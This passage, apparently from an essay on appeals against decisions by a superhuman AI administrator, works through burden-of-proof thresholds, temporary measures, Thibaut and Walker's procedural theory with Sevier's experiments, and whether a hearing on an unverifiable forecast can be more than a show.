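### Who loses when the panel cannot tell

Even with good evidence and honest experts, the panel will sometimes remain unsure. The outcome of the appeal then depends on which side bears the burden of proof, and the panel needs to know how sure it must be before it upholds a decision.

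Let *p* be the probability that the decision is right, given everything the panel knows. Let *w* be the cost of upholding a wrong decision and *r* the cost of overturning a right one. Upholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*, because it does harm only if the decision is wrong. Overturning has an expected cost of *pr*. The panel should therefore uphold the decision if

(1 − *p*)*w* < *pr*

Adding *pw* to both sides gives *w* < *p*(*w* + *r*), so the condition is

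*p* > *w*/(*w* + *r*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *w* to *r*. If upholding a wrong decision is nine times as bad as overturning a right one, we can set *w* = 9 and *r* = 1, which gives a threshold of 90%.

| *w* | *r* | Uphold if the chance that the decision is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |

Suppose, in the factory case, that the law allows the authority to close a factory only if the chance of serious contamination exceeds 5%. Then *p* is the probability that a sound forecast would exceed 5%, not the 8% chance of contamination itself. The panel could be 95% sure that a sound forecast would exceed 5% and still think that contamination will probably never happen.

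The formula can also favour upholding the order. If the town has no other source of water, overturning a justified order might be four times as bad as upholding an unjustified one. The panel should then uphold the closure even if it thinks the order is probably unjustified. Choosing *w* and *r* is a value judgement, so a legislature should set them in advance, before anyone knows which side they will help. The courts that convicted postmasters on Horizon's figures in effect did the opposite of setting a strict threshold, by presuming that the computer was reliable.

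A threshold of 90% is hard to reach on convincing arguments alone, and even a unanimous vote may not reach it. If three arbiters who are each right 60% of the time all vote to uphold a decision, the chance that it is right rises only to 77%, even if their errors are independent. Passing 90% would take six such arbiters, all agreeing.

### Good decisions that nobody can verify

A strict threshold may forfeit much of the benefit of a superhuman administrator, because no human may be able to confirm some of its best decisions. Suppose it issues 1,000 contested orders, 85% of which are right, and the panel can't check any of them. With a 90% threshold, the panel will overturn all 1,000, losing 850 good orders to stop 150 bad ones.

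Overturning every order is still the better choice under the weights that produced the threshold. It does 850 units of harm, while upholding every order does 1,350 (150 × 9). Anyone who finds this result absurd should probably question whether a wrong closure is nine times as bad as a wrong reprieve.

More seriously, the threshold stops distinguishing one case from another. If the administrator were right 95% of the time, the panel would uphold all 1,000 orders, including the 50 wrong ones. Its ruling on this factory would depend only on the administrator's general record.

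Even the record can mislead, because people whom the administrator has wronged are more likely to appeal. Suppose 99% of 10,000 orders are right. If half of the 100 people with wrong orders appeal, but only 5% of the 9,900 with right ones do, the panel will see 50 wrong orders and 495 right ones, so only about 91% of the orders it reviews will be right.

One reply is that, besides closing the factory or leaving it alone, the panel could let it run at half capacity for six weeks while a drilling company tests the clay. Suppose this causes a loss of 0.3 on the same scale, whoever is right, and that the borehole settles the question. With *p* at 85%, the expected loss is 1.35 from upholding the closure and 0.85 from overturning it, so the temporary measure's loss is much lower than either. It remains the best choice whenever *p* is between 30% and about 97%.

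The reply is much weaker when the panel learns nothing by waiting. After six weeks without a useful test, it would have lost 0.3 and would still face the same choice. Some measures also look reversible but aren't. A factory that closes "temporarily" for a year may lose its customers and never reopen, and solvent that reaches the wells during a delay is hard to remove. Temporary orders should at least have an expiry date, since an authority that already has its restriction has little reason to finish the test.

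### Questions of truth and questions of fair shares

The threshold assumes that a hearing exists to avoid harmful mistakes. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that the main aim is accuracy in some disputes and fairness between the parties in others. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes and tests their theory.

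Thibaut and Walker distinguish cognitive conflicts from conflicts of interest. In a cognitive conflict, everyone benefits from the correct answer, as scientists ideally do when they disagree. In a conflict of interest, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the aim is a fair division. Thibaut and Walker also separate control over the final decision from control over the process, which means developing and choosing the evidence.

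For cognitive conflicts, Thibaut and Walker recommend giving a third party control over both the evidence and the decision, because a single inquirer can search for information with one consistent strategy. For conflicts of interest, they recommend that a third party decide but the opposing parties control the evidence, since the parties can best explain their own circumstances. They class practically all lawsuits as conflicts of interest. For the rare disputes with important elements of both, they propose two stages, the first to settle the truth and the second to decide fair shares.

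The factory case fits the two-stage plan fairly well. An investigator could lead the inquiry into the forecast, and the owner, the workers and the town could then argue about how much risk to accept. But the first stage is not a true cognitive conflict, because the owner gains from a low forecast whether or not it is correct. That is a good reason to let advocates criticise the investigator's report.

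The two stages may also be hard to separate. Thibaut and Walker wrote after a failed American campaign for a "science court", which would have ruled on the facts behind disputed policies. At a public hearing in 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from moral and political questions. In the factory case, somebody must decide how much solvent counts as "serious" contamination before anyone can calculate an 8% chance of it.

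Thibaut and Walker's experiments suggested that people generally prefer adversarial procedure whatever the outcome, apparently because it gives the parties more voice and control. But in a later study, Americans thought adversarial procedure was fairer, while Dutch participants thought inquisitorial procedure was. Another found that people rated the two equally fair if they believed the court applied the procedure reasonably.

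In one of Sevier's own experiments, people read about a lawsuit under one procedure or the other and rated it on seven-point scales.

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the truth | 4.62 | 5.13 |
| Treats people justly | 5.08 | 3.67 |
| Is legitimate | 4.97 | 4.98 |

Participants thus saw a trade-off but considered the two procedures equally legitimate. Another experiment asked 339 Americans about a driver accused of hitting a child. Adversarial procedure was chosen by 67% when the dispute was about whether the driver had been careful enough, but by only 45% when it was about whether he was the driver. People also saw the liability stage of a trial as more concerned with truth than the punishment stage. Sevier concludes that Thibaut and Walker were wrong to treat nearly every legal case as a conflict of interest.

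These ratings measure what people believe, so they can't show that either procedure finds the truth more often. Sevier's inquisitorial version also let the parties ask only minor clarifying questions, a smaller role than a German court would give them. Diamond and Zeisel had made a similar complaint about Thibaut and Walker's experiments. A mixed procedure that let both sides ask substantive questions might lose much less in perceived fairness.

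### A hearing the challenger cannot win

Zuckerman argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that courts depend on adversarial hearings for their legitimacy, by which he means the public's belief that a court has the right to demand compliance. In an open courtroom, people see opponents argue before someone who engages with their beliefs, emotions and circumstances. Zuckerman thinks a machine can't do this because it has no first-person experience. He expects machine judging to spread first among people who can't afford lawyers. They may like it for a while because it is cheap, fast and consistent, but could later lose their loyalty to the law.

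Zuckerman warns about the future but does not test public opinion. Sevier's participants found a judge-led trial just as legitimate as an adversarial one, which counts against the idea that legitimacy requires opposing parties to run the case. Zuckerman's argument is stronger as a defence of public hearings before human judges, which German administrative courts also hold.

Lawrence Solum's *Procedural justice* (2004) reaches a related conclusion without relying on public opinion. It holds that a procedure must aim at accuracy but also give people reasonable rights to take part, because a ruling needs their participation to be legitimate. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents the argument that a court's authority depends on a human judge writing reasons specific to the case, which the loser can contest.

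A panel that upheld the closure because the administrator is right 95% of the time would fail De Oliveira's test. The owner can dispute a claim about the clay but can do nothing about a general statistic. But when nobody can check the forecast, that statistic may be the best evidence available, and ignoring it would make the panel's rulings less accurate.

Critics can therefore object that a hearing on the forecast would be only for show. The owner would speak and the panel would listen politely, but the order would stand whatever anyone said. Such a hearing might still score well on a questionnaire about voice and respect. It would then be worse than no hearing, because it would persuade people that somebody had checked the decision.

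The objection doesn't apply to every part of the appeal. The owner can win the challenge to the sensor readings if a fresh sample comes back clean, and the challenge to the accepted level of risk if the panel decides that 300 jobs matter more. Participation on these points is valuable even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because the owner and the workers know things about the site and the town that aren't in any record.

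Auditors could test whether the hearing on the forecast is a sham by planting serious errors in test cases and seeing whether challengers ever get the order overturned. If they never do, the government should stop presenting that part of the appeal as a real chance to win. It could instead tell owners that the panel relies on the administrator's record, publish that record, and compensate owners who lose a factory because of a forecast that nobody could check.
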